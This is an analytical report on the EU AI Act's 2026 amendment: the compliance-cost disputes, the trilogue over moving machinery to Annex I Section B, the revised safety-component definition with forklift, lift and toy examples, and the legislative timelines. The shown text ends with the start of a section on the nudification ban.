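In its Q&A of 9 April, DIGITALEUROPE estimated that a 50-person company that builds an AI safety component into its product would face initial compliance costs of close to €600,000, plus €150,000 every year. It attributed the method to the Commission, specifically to the study behind the AI Act's impact assessment.

On 7 May, DIGITALEUROPE said in a press release, *AI omnibus* (2026), that moving machinery to Section B "eliminates up to €600,000 in duplicative Year 1 compliance costs" for a typical small or medium-sized firm. This time the footnote cited a March 2025 study of AI standards by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, published by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute.

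Within a month, the €600,000 cost of complying was being presented as the saving from the move. The two can be equal only if a machine maker in Section B spends nothing on AI requirements. But the Q&A says that "all high-risk obligations remain", and if so, the firm will still have to check its data and document its system once the Commission has written the rules. The real saving is the part of the €600,000 spent on duplicated work, and DIGITALEUROPE gives no breakdown that would let us calculate it.

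The firm is not typical either. The association estimated the total burden at €31 billion over five years for 2.2 million European manufacturers, an average of about €14,000 each. A company with the costs in the Q&A would spend €600,000 in the first year and €150,000 in each of the next four, or €1.2 million in total. Dividing €31 billion by €1.2 million gives roughly 26,000 companies, a little over 1% of the 2.2 million. If both estimates are right, the other 99% or so would have no costs of this kind, presumably because they don't make high-risk AI.

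The description of the €31 billion figure changed in a similar way. The Q&A describes it as the burden of the two-track system, but after the April talks DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, spoke of avoiding up to €31 billion in "unnecessary compliance costs". A small company that does build an AI safety component may well face high costs, but these figures don't show how much of them the move to Section B would remove.

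### The Council's compromise package

The Cypriot presidency thought it could remove most of the duplication while keeping the laws in Section A. Its note of 17 April proposed five changes.

The most important proposal would have let the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where a Section A law already gave equal or better protection, provided that the overall level of protection did not fall. For instance, if the Commission found the Machinery Regulation's logging rules as good as the AI Act's, it could exempt machine makers from the AI Act's logging rules. The AI Act would apply until the Commission acted, whereas under Section B its requirements don't reach manufacturers until the Commission acts. Delay by the Commission would therefore cost companies money under the proposal but leave users with less protection under Section B, and this was probably the real disagreement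 between the two institutions.

The presidency also offered a narrower definition of "safety component", meant to exclude functions that serve only convenience or performance. Parliament had wanted a similar change but put it in the classification rules of Article 6. Another change would have spared companies from listing risks that a system's intended purpose "manifestly" does not pose. Industry had complained that the maker of a machine part would have to go through every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the presidency agreed that the text wasn't clear enough on this.

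The other two changes were a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining procedures and a statement that manufacturers can still choose their assessment procedure when they add high-risk AI to a product. The presidency conceded that companies weren't using the AI Act's existing provisions for merging paperwork because they were unsure how these worked. That supports DIGITALEUROPE's complaint about the law in practice, but it is also a reason to try guidance before restructuring Annex I.

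In case Parliament refused, the presidency asked the other governments how much further they would go.

| Option | What governments would accept |
|---|---|
| A | The five-part package and nothing else |
| B | The package, plus work by the European standards bodies on when AI requirements need to supplement sector law, with integrated testing |
| C | The package, plus a clarification in Article 6 of which risks count, aimed at machinery and radio equipment |
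| D | Option C, plus the transfer of some laws to Section B, with the Machinery Regulation as the example |

Eleven days before the next round of talks, the presidency had raised in writing the possibility of moving only machinery out of Section A. None of the four options singled out medical devices.

### Why the talks of 28 April failed

The second trilogue, a negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, began in Strasbourg on 28 April and lasted twelve hours. According to Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex, whom Bracy cites, it broke down around two in the morning over the transfer from Section A to Section B. The negotiators had already agreed on the new dates for the high-risk rules. A European source told Agence Europe that the two sides were "not that far apart" on the four other unsettled subjects, which included the deepfake ban and the powers of the AI Office.

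News reports made the dispute sound wider than it was. The Next Web (2026), for example, listed connected cars among the products in dispute, although the EU had put vehicles in Section B from the start.

Parliament's negotiators pressed for a complete transfer, with support from Germany. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had recently backed looser rules for industrial AI, and a spokesperson for Siemens wanted the reform to end "double regulation". After the talks, Kokalari said the Council had to show it was "serious about cutting bureaucracy". Others on Parliament's side disagreed with her, including Benifei, who wanted to look for alternatives with the Council. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP following the file for the Greens, called the outcome "a German EPP coup together with the far right", because the EPP had relied on parties to its right.

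She also told Reuters that "Big Tech is probably popping champagne" while European companies that had prepared for the rules faced chaos. The uncertainty was real, since without a deal the high-risk rules for Annex III would start on 2 August, before the standards were finished. It is less clear that big technology companies were the winners, because the pressure over Annex I came largely from European manufacturers.

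Bonefeld-Dahl, by contrast, welcomed the delay as another chance to get the law right. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act as Benifei's adviser, saw nothing positive in it and feared it would cause the whole amendment to fail and would damage the standards work.

### How they settled on machinery alone

Germany narrowed its request two days later. At an informal meeting of ministers in Cyprus on 30 April, its state secretary for digital affairs, Markus Richter, recommended moving industrial regulation out of Section A and leaving "the rest" there. That was close to the presidency's option D. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said at the same time his country wanted "simplification, but not deregulation".

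On 5 May Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said she was "very confident" of a deal. The negotiators met again on 6 May and that night reached a deal that moved machinery to Section B and kept the other eleven laws in Section A.

Negotiators had several reasons to move machinery and no other sector. Machinery law already had rules on AI, so moving it would leave a smaller gap than moving toys or lifts. The sector mattered greatly to Germany, the largest member state calling for change, and the presidency had already named it as a possible concession. The August deadline also meant that a second failure would hurt everyone. Medical devices had a similar problem with overlapping rules, but the separate reform gave negotiators a reason to leave them for later.

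The industry's reaction was mixed. Bonefeld-Dahl called the result for machinery "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0", a reference to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, but complained that the negotiators had "dropped the ball" for medical technology and connected devices. MedTech Europe pointed to the Council's insistence on parallel requirements. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the law firm Taylor Wessing told device makers to expect the argument to continue in the reform of the device laws.

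## What did the 2026 amendment change for AI in products?

The deal of 6 May became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It deleted the machinery entry from Section A of Annex I and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B as point 21. Companies covered by the eleven laws that stayed in Section A got smaller concessions. The amendment tightened the test for which AI counts as a safety component and requires the Commission to relax AI Act duties where a product law already protects people equally well.

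### Which AI now counts as a safety component

Under the 2024 definition, a component qualified as a safety component if it "fulfils a safety function", or if its failure or malfunction endangered the health and safety of people or property. The Act didn't define "safety function". Parliament and the Council concluded that this left companies unsure which components qualified, and that the high-risk class might grow beyond what the dangers justified. Their new definition keeps the old wording and adds that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property.

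The change is modest. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 still quote the old definition, but they already explain "safety function" in almost the same words as the new one. The provider has a good deal of control over the intended purpose, which is whatever it states in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. It has less control over the failure test, which depends on what happens to people when the system goes wrong.

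The amendment also added Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b). Under Article 6(1a), AI "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control isn't a safety component. Under Article 6(1b), such a system is nonetheless a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

The draft guidelines show how the two paragraphs work together with the example of an AI system that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance. Although the system is meant to save fuel, it is a safety component if bad tuning could produce carbon monoxide. An AI system that only plans the heating around a family's habits isn't one, because at worst it could leave them cold or raise their bill. The Commission counts missed detections, false alarms, slow reactions and a gradual loss of accuracy as failures. The danger has to be more than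 theoretical, and a purely financial loss doesn't count.

Because of the override, Article 6(1a) probably excludes little that the old definition clearly covered. During the negotiations, the trade union federation industriAll Europe wrote to Kokalari that narrowing the definition risked "de facto deregulation" of AI that affects workers' safety. Article 6(1b) meets most of that objection, since a maker can't escape the high-risk rules by describing a dangerous system as a convenience.

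The amendment does leave a gap for property. Suppose an AI system speeds up a packing machine, and a fault would damage the goods but couldn't hurt anyone. The failure test in the definition still includes property, but Article 6(1b) covers only health and safety. So Article 6(1a) seems to exclude the system, and nothing brings it back in. Arguably, though, a function that could destroy a warehouse's stock isn't "non-safety related". The final guidelines should settle this.

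Article 6(1c) concerns the other condition for being high-risk, that the product must undergo an outside assessment. A product doesn't meet this condition if it needs the assessment solely because of risks other than health and safety, such as its use of the radio spectrum. The high-risk rules therefore don't apply to a phone with an AI antenna tuner.

On a plain reading, Article 6(1c) would take most radio equipment out of the high-risk class unless another Annex I law also covers it. This is because the Radio Equipment Directive lets manufacturers assess health and safety themselves. It makes a notified body compulsory only for certain other requirements, such as spectrum use and data protection, and only if the manufacturer hasn't fully applied harmonised standards. A smartwatch that detects falls but isn't a medical device could drop out, for example. Electronics companies failed to get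 the directive moved to Section B, but they may have got most of what they wanted from Article 6(1c).

### A forklift, a lift and a toy

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift truck that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system doesn't recognise the person, and the driver has to brake himself. Ståhl and Romani, both leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), worry that any further narrowing of the definition could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk class.

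The enacted wording doesn't do that. The system is meant to prevent injury, and a missed detection endangers somebody, so it qualifies as a safety component on both grounds. Calling it "driver assistance" in the brochure wouldn't change its classification. datalawgy's summary of the Commission's drafts, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, lists collision detection in machinery among the examples of safety components.

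The forklift's brake also has to meet the condition on outside assessment. According to minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess products in Part A of one of its lists, such as safety components with self-evolving behaviour. The maker of a Part B product, such as a protective device that detects people, may assess it without a notified body if the maker has fully applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

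Using this option doesn't remove a maker's system from the high-risk class. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's briefing, calls this the most significant practical clarification for companies in the drafts. The braking system is therefore probably high-risk even if its developers froze its software after training, so that it isn't clearly "self-evolving".

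Predictive maintenance software in a lift uses sensor readings to forecast when a part will need repair. Whether it is a safety component depends on the part. The European Commission counts detecting wear in safety-related parts as a safety function, so software that monitors the brake or the suspension ropes is a safety component. Software that forecasts when the cabin lights will fail is not, and Article 6(1a) now makes that almost indisputable.

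Software that a company sells to building owners to save on call-outs falls in between. A missed warning may cause no more than a breakdown if technicians still inspect the lift on a fixed schedule, but it could leave a dangerously worn part in service if the owner has cut inspections because of the software. The maker would be wise to state in the instructions which kind of maintenance the software assumes. Selling the software as an online service makes no difference, since add-ons and remote services can also be high-risk under the draft guidelines. Lift law always involves a notified body, so the condition on outside assessment is met.

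A connected toy can contain several AI systems, only some of which are safety components. According to datalawgy, a program that recommends music isn't a safety component, but one that stops a ride-on toy at the top of the stairs is.

A talking doll is meant to entertain, but the draft guidelines include harm to mental health, such as trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to manage ordinary tasks. If the doll could plausibly encourage a child to hurt herself, Article 6(1b) can reasonably be read as making its conversation software a safety component, though neither a court nor the Commission has applied that reading to a doll.

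Article 6(1c) would exclude the doll if it needed an outside assessment only because of its wireless connection. But toy law exists to protect children's health and safety, and an assessment it requires for that reason still counts towards high-risk status. The William Fry briefing reports that the Commission treats toys like machinery here. A toy can still be high-risk even if its maker applies harmonised standards and does its own assessment.

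### What the sectors left in Section A gained

Makers of lifts, toys and medical devices with high-risk AI still have to meet the AI Act's requirements directly from 2 August 2028, but a new provision, Article 2(13), lets the Commission limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The Cypriot presidency's April proposal had covered only Articles 9 to 15. The added articles include those on quality management, record keeping, correcting faults after sale, and the duties of importers and distributors. Monitoring after sale, accident reporting and the duties of deployers fall outside these articles, so the Commission can't limit them.

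Two conditions apply, and both must hold:

- The product law has a requirement that gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection of health, safety or fundamental rights".
- Limiting the AI Act duty doesn't reduce the Act's overall level of protection.

Because the first condition uses the word "or", someone could argue that a product law satisfies it by protecting patients' health as well as the AI Act does, even if that law contains nothing on discrimination. The second condition guards against this, because dropping a duty to look for bias would lower the overall level of protection unless the product law had something similar.

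Device law already requires the maker of software that looks for tumours on medical scans to have a quality management system, so the Commission could probably excuse the maker from much of Article 17. Excusing the maker from Article 10 would be harder, since device law has no close equivalent to the rules on training data. For lifts, there may be almost no requirements to relax.

The Machinery Regulation would have been an obvious candidate for Article 2(13) because it has more rules on AI than any other law that was in Section A, but it is no longer in that section. Medical devices are the next best candidate, and the separate reform of device law may remove them from Section A too. Article 2(13) could end up available mainly to sectors whose laws overlap least with the AI Act.

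The Commission, not the companies, decides whether a product law is good enough. It has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts that specify which AI systems are affected, which duties are limited, and by how much. If it misses that deadline, makers have to prepare for the full set of duties.

The Commission's guidelines on combining the paperwork are due by 1 August 2027, one day before the deadline for the delegated acts. Publishing the two together would make more sense, because a company can't plan its combined file until it knows which AI duties will remain.

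Article 40 now requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies, "without undue delay", for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and their product law together. Parliament and the Council hope that this will reduce repeated testing and paperwork. The request covers every law in Annex I, so it could help carmakers and machine makers too. Article 42 now repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under this rule, high-risk AI that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

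Article 43(3) now confirms that makers keep the option of assessing their own products when they add high-risk AI, provided they have applied standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements.

The amendment also adds a rule for systems that are high-risk both as a use listed in Annex III and as a regulated product. For example, Annex III lists software that decides which emergency patients a hospital should treat first, a use for which the provider checks its own work. But the software may also be a medical device, which normally needs a notified body. In that case the product law's procedure applies, and a notified body has to assess the software.

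How much these changes help depends on standards and assessors that are still in short supply. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), an essay by the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, points out that a combined assessment is possible only if enough notified bodies are competent in both the AI Act and the product law. The amendment is meant to increase their number. A body can apply once for designation under both laws if the product law provides for a single application, and a body that works under several Section A laws needs to apply for designation under the AI Act only once. A new Annex XIV gives each kind of AI system a code, so that a designation shows which kinds the body can assess.

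Raposo calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that it gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain". This is a fair description of the postponement but less fair to the amendment as a whole. Her essay does not discuss the transfer of machinery or Article 2(13), both of which change what companies have to do.

### The forklift before and after the amendment

The move to Section B changes the rules for the forklift's braking system more than it changes the system's classification. The table compares the 2024 Act with the current law.

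| | Under the 2024 Act | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General safety of the truck | Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation |
| AI requirements on the maker | Articles 8 to 15, from 2 August 2027 | Requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |
| Reporting serious accidents | Article 73 | Whatever the Commission takes over from Article 73 |
| Employer's duty to inform workers about the system | Article 26 | None under the AI Act |
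| Fines | AI Act maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches | National penalties for breaches of machinery law |

The Machinery Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027. A forklift sold that spring would have had no AI Act requirements to meet under either version of the Act. One sold in autumn 2027 would have had to meet them under the 2024 timetable, but now doesn't. That one-year delay comes from the postponement, which also applies to lifts and medical devices. The move to Section B makes a difference only from August 2028, when Articles 8 to 15 would have applied to the forklift automatically if machinery had stayed in Section A. Because machinery is now in Section B, the Commission has to write the rules first.

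A new part of Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation obliges the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of that regulation, which contains the safety requirements for machines and is separate from the AI Act's Annex III. The additions must reflect the relevant parts of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, along with its rules on quality management, log keeping, monitoring after sale and accident reporting. They must also ensure "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act.

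Parliament and the Council included a temporary arrangement for standards. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, a system that complies with the AI Act's standards is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. As of December 2026 this presumption has little effect, because the AI Act standards are incomplete and the Commission hasn't yet added the machinery requirements they would count towards. It should become more useful in 2028, because specialised machinery standards will probably arrive later than the delegated acts.

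In the meantime, Ahmadi and Haas (2026) of the law firm Taylor Wessing advise makers to assess risks using current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology as well if they want to avoid liability.

Ståhl and Romani argue that this leaves workers uncertain about their protection, because the safeguards are on hold in "a regulatory lay-by" and nobody knows how many will survive intact. They also reject the temporary use of AI Act standards as a solution, because "standards cannot replace the law". They are right about that, since a standard can't oblige a maker to do anything the law doesn't require.

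By contrast, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, reports that lawmakers said they wanted to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them. The Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full, and the maker should also be spared a second assessment under the AI Act. But EUROGIP accepts that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

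The unions overstate the immediate loss. Ståhl and Romani write that the AI Act's obligations "no longer apply" to AI safety components in machinery, but those obligations had never started to apply. Their claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent obligations specific to AI is right about training data but too broad in general. CEN-CENELEC's *'Don't Stop Me Now'*, a notice about the ETUC's campaign against delaying the regulation, lists mandatory independent assessment of machinery that uses AI for safety functions as one of the regulation's merits.

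The forklift story shows the difference. The driver in it has no record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The Machinery Regulation already requires software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. But this data is meant for national authorities, so a driver or safety representative may never see it. And a log of what the brake did that day wouldn't show whether its developers had trained it on enough pictures of people half hidden by boxes.

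The criticism that the amendment leaves machinery in limbo is much stronger for the period after August 2028. The amendment has no provision for the Commission missing its deadline, so machinery would not return to Section A, and the AI Act's requirements would not apply in the meantime. A forklift maker would then have to follow the Machinery Regulation as it stands, possibly for years.

Other early verdicts differ mainly in how much they trust the Commission to deliver. The day after the deal, industriAll Europe called it "a dangerous turning point" and said it created "a major regulatory gap". The federation also saw the deal as part of a pattern, since the EU had cut the number of machine categories that always need an outside assessment from 25 to six while negotiating the Machinery Regulation in 2023. That gives unions good reason to be suspicious, although two of those six categories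 are the ones for self-evolving AI.

EU product rules apply in Northern Ireland, so its Department for the Economy has to follow the change. The department described it as "largely a technical product-regulation alignment measure". That is accurate about what manufacturers have to do today, but it leaves out the employer's duties under Article 26, which the Commission has no mandate to replace.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects to the whole approach, arguing in *The AI Omnibus* that harms from AI "do not fit neatly into product safety boxes". The harms from an emergency brake mostly do fit, because recognising some people less reliably than others is discrimination, but it is also a collision risk that a machinery inspector should care about. The objection would be stronger for software that watches how the driver works and scores his performance. But Annex III of the AI Act lists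 employee monitoring, so a separate program of that kind remains subject to the Act even when it runs on a forklift.

### What the Commission still has to decide

The hardest question for the delegated acts is what it means for a machinery rule to "reflect" the AI Act. The Commission could copy Article 10 almost word for word and require the forklift maker to check that its training data represent the people and conditions in a warehouse. Or it could require the brake to recognise people reliably and let the maker choose the method. Both would reflect Article 10 in some sense, but only the first would oblige the maker to examine the data before an accident. The requirement of a consistent level of protection favours the first, stricter option but doesn't quite settle the question.

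Some of the duties also fit awkwardly into the Machinery Regulation's Annex III, which is mostly about how to design and build a machine. Reporting an accident or running a quality management system is a task for the company, often long after the machine has left the factory. The Commission's new power lets it add health and safety requirements to the annex, but not rewrite the articles that set out manufacturers' general duties and the work of the authorities. The Commission will therefore have to find a way to write a reporting duty as a safety requirement and make clear which authority receives the report.

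The mandate also leaves out the written agreement with suppliers that Article 25 of the AI Act requires. Many forklift makers will buy their vision software from another company. Unless the delegated acts deal with this indirectly, the maker will have to negotiate for the information and technical access it needs, and a small manufacturer may not have much bargaining power.

The AI Act's exemption for product types already on sale protects makers of lifts and medical devices, but product laws normally apply to each machine when the maker first puts it on the market, however old the design is. Forklift makers could therefore face a stricter deadline in August 2028 than the companies that stayed in Section A, unless the Commission provides for a similar transition. The fixed date may not leave the Commission much room to do so.

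The machinery expert group's April meeting suggests one practical solution for older models. Certificates under the old Machinery Directive remain valid until they expire, but a machine that has to meet the new regulation's AI requirements can get a supplementary certificate covering only those. The Commission could let notified bodies issue similar certificates for the delegated acts, so that a maker wouldn't need to have the whole truck reassessed.

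There is little sign of progress since July. Ståhl and Romani wrote in August that the Commission had "launched a proposal" to add the AI requirements, but they were probably referring to the mandate. No draft delegated act seems to have been public by early December 2026. Even the preparations for the existing Machinery Regulation were incomplete in April. The European Commission and the standards bodies had nearly finished checking about 670 older standards against that regulation, but members of the group were concerned that the standards covered AI only partly and that guidance was still pending. The group provisionally planned to meet again on 22 October.

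Another law discussed at the April meeting suggests roughly how long the rules might take. The EU adopted a regulation on mobile machinery that travels on public roads in December 2024, and the Commission had a first draft of its detailed rules about sixteen months later. At the same speed, a draft for AI in machinery would appear in late 2027. That would leave about eight months for comments, revision, scrutiny by Parliament and the Council, and any changes manufacturers need to make. The Commission might be quicker this time, because the road rules needed 27 annexes and much of the AI text already exists in the AI Act. But the mandate sets a deadline only for the rules to apply, not for the Commission to publish them, so forklift makers could get very little notice.

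## How is the AI Act amended, and how long does it take?

The Commission can itself write the new AI rules for machinery because Parliament and the Council gave it that power. Most larger changes to the AI Act, including a wholly new set of duties for the makers of frontier models, need a new law passed through the same procedure as the original Act. The original Act took 1,198 days from proposal to entry into force, and the 2026 amendment took 250.

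### The ordinary legislative procedure

Under Article 294 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, amending the AI Act starts with a proposal from the Commission. The Treaty lets others propose laws in a few special cases, but these don't include single-market laws like the AI Act. Parliament or the Council can ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons, so even a unanimous Parliament can't start amending the Act by itself.

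Once the Commission has made a proposal, Parliament and the Council can delete, rewrite or add to its text. The Commission may change the proposal until the Council has acted, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2015 that the Commission may withdraw a proposal if amendments would defeat the proposal's purpose. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that the EU should leave the matter to its member states, but they can't block the proposal on their own.

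Parliament and the Council then each work out a position. In Parliament, one or more committees draft a report and the full chamber votes on it. In the Council, national officials negotiate until ambassadors or ministers can agree on a mandate. The Treaty sets no time limit for this stage, known as the first reading, so either institution can stop a proposal by not acting on it.

The next step is the trilogues, informal talks that Article 294 doesn't mention. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) explains that they are held because Parliament and the Council must agree on an identical text. The Commission also takes part and has more influence than a mediator normally would. If the Commission accepts the changes to its proposal, the Council can approve them by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If it doesn't,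 Article 293 requires the Council to be unanimous, so any government can block the deal.

Once the negotiators have a deal, Parliament votes on the text and the Council then votes on Parliament's position. Either can still reject it. If the Council adopts a different text, the proposal goes to a second reading, where each institution has three months to act, or four with an extension. Parliament can then reject the proposal outright by an absolute majority of its members. If the Council won't accept all of Parliament's amendments, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from Parliament and the Council has six weeks, or eight at most, to agree on a joint text. The proposal fails if the committee can't agree or if either institution rejects the joint text.

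According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), Parliament and the Council adopted 86% of laws at first reading in the 2019–2024 term and the rest at an "early second reading", where Parliament approves a Council text that the two sides have already negotiated. Laws concluded at first reading took an average of 17 months, and those concluded at second reading took 39, according to earlier figures from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024).

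Finally, the presidents of Parliament and the Council sign the law, and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. It enters into force twenty days later unless the text sets another date. Some rules can start to apply later, as the AI Act's high-risk requirements do. No institution can veto the law at this stage. A government can ask the Court of Justice to annul it, but companies have to comply in the meantime unless the Court suspends it.

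### The two calendars

Niestadt's (2026) summary for the European Parliament's research service gives the main dates for the amendment up to Parliament's final vote. The later dates are in the published law.

| Step | Original AI Act | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Council's mandate | 6 December 2022 | 13 March 2026 |
| Parliament's mandate | 14 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
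| First trilogue | 14 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| Political deal | 8 December 2023 | Night of 6–7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's final vote | 13 March 2024 | 16 June 2026 |
| Council's approval | 21 May 2024 | 29 June 2026 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | 8 July 2026 |
| Publication | 12 July 2024 | 24 July 2026 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
| Total | 1,198 days | 250 days |

The Council of the European Union's April note dates Parliament's mandate to 25 March, but Parliament's resolution, reproduced in the Council's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), gives the date as 26 March.

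Both laws passed at first reading, and compared with the average for such laws, the original Act took more than twice as long and the amendment less than half as long. Most of the difference arose before Parliament and the Council began negotiating with each other. They took 784 days to agree on their separate positions for the original Act and 127 days for the amendment. Parliament's committees spent months in 2021 arguing over which should lead on the original Act, and MEPs later tabled more than 3,000 amendments to the proposal.

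The trilogues took 177 days for the original Act and 42 for the amendment. After the deal, legal checks, translation, votes and publication took another 237 days for the original Act and 81 for the amendment. Those 237 days were almost as long as the amendment took from start to finish. To save time, Parliament and the Council had the amendment enter into force three days after publication instead of the usual twenty.

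The figure of 250 days excludes preparation. The European Commission opened its first consultation on simplifying digital rules on 9 April 2025. It received 718 responses to the spring round and 513 more to a call for evidence that autumn. Counted from that first consultation, the amendment took 474 days. The original Act's time would also be longer if it included preparation, since the Commission had published a white paper on AI regulation in February 2020.

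### Why the amendment was fast

Failing to reach a deal would have been worse for both sides, because the high-risk rules for Annex III would then have started on 2 August 2026 without the standards in place. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm blog post, attributes the pace to this pressure and adds that Cyprus had made the file a priority for its Council presidency.

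On 19 November 2025, along with the AI Act amendments, the Commission proposed changes to the EU's data and privacy laws and a system of digital wallets for businesses. Parliament was still working on both when negotiators reached the AI deal in May, according to its statement on the deal. Neither had a deadline like the one in August, but that can't explain the whole difference in speed, because the data proposal was also more controversial.

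The Council and Parliament also agreed early on the main point, the postponement of the high-risk rules. The Commission had wanted these rules to start once standards or other support were available, with final dates as a backstop. By 18 March, the Council and Parliament's committees had both replaced this with the same fixed dates. The committee vote was 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Niestadt's March briefing. The postponement was therefore more or less settled when the trilogues began, and negotiators could spend their time on the other issues.

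The Commission saved time by skipping the impact assessment, the study of costs, benefits and alternatives that normally accompanies a major proposal. It argued that the changes were "technical in nature" and that there were no real policy options to compare. This argument is reasonable for changing a date or simplifying a form, but less so for moving supervision of many AI systems from national authorities to Brussels. Niestadt notes that some stakeholders disagreed with the Commission and that Parliament had asked for impact assessments of all legislative proposals.

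Parliament's rules also made the final vote quicker. The chairs of the two lead committees presented the whole deal as a single amendment, number 118. Two groups on the right, Patriots for Europe and the European Conservatives and Reformists, had tabled fourteen other amendments, but MEPs would vote on these only if they first passed a procedural motion. Parliament adopted the deal and none of the rival amendments. The Council's ambassadors had already confirmed the compromise on 13 May, as the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) records, so MEPs knew the Council would accept the text if they did not change it.

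The deal had less support than Parliament's opening position. In March, MEPs had backed that position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In June, the European Parliament counted 423 votes for the final text, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The majority was still comfortable, but many MEPs who had wanted an amendment evidently had reservations about this one.

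The agreement mostly showed how quickly the EU can postpone rules, although Kokalari, one of the two MEPs in charge, said it showed that "politics can move just as quickly as technology". Even as a postponement, it wasn't especially quick. In 2025 the EU delayed its rules on companies' sustainability reporting in 50 days, from proposal to entry into force, by putting the delay in a separate short law and leaving the disputed changes for another. The AI amendment combined the delay with all the other changes, and one of them nearly caused it to fail.

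The talks of 28 April failed over Annex I, because the negotiators could not agree on which product laws should leave Section A. They then had very little time left. The steps after the eventual deal took 81 days, so at the same pace a deal after 13 May would have missed the August deadline. The institutions could perhaps have moved faster, for example by shortening the 16 days between signature and publication, but they would probably still have missed the deadline if a second meeting had failed.

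### How general-purpose models got into the original Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified AI systems by their intended purpose, such as marking exams or controlling a lift door. A model that could write a poem, a job advert or software had no single intended purpose, so it wasn't clear how to classify it.

EU governments were discussing how the Act should treat general-purpose systems before ChatGPT existed. In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council suggested a clause under which these systems would not, in themselves, fall under the Act. The French presidency instead proposed requirements for them in spring 2022. The Council adopted a version of the French proposal in its negotiating mandate of 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. General-purpose systems that companies might use for high-risk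 purposes would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had decided in a later measure how those requirements would apply.

ChatGPT's success made that look inadequate. Parliament, which hadn't yet settled its position, added separate duties for "foundation models", then the term for large models that others could build on. Its June 2023 text would have required developers to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and register their models. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used for training.

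The trilogues of 2023 thus had to reconcile two different approaches. By October negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with light duties for all such models and stricter ones for the most powerful. In November France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties, partly because they feared that binding rules would hold back European companies such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. For some weeks it seemed that the dispute might prevent the Act from passing.

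The negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose AI models in a session that began on 6 December 2023 and ran through the night. They kept the tiers and made the duties binding, but also gave codes of practice a central role in showing compliance. These rules became Chapter V, which includes extra duties for models with systemic risk. The negotiators then spent much of the remaining time on police use of facial recognition.

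That deal came just over a year after ChatGPT's release. The duties of model providers began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after the release, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, after 44 months. The one-year negotiation was quick by EU standards, and it was possible only because the AI Act had already been proposed but not yet adopted. If Parliament and the Council had adopted the Act in the summer of 2022, they would have needed a new Commission proposal to add Chapter V.

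The European Parliament elections in June 2024 also helped speed up the negotiations. A new Parliament can take up its predecessor's unfinished laws, but it may have different priorities and negotiators, so everyone had a reason to finish by the spring.

### The nudification ban

"Nudification" apps turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic image of them naked. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 didn't mention them. Early in January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, which caused an international scandal. The scandal was probably the main reason negotiators took up the subject, although campaigners had complained about such apps for years.

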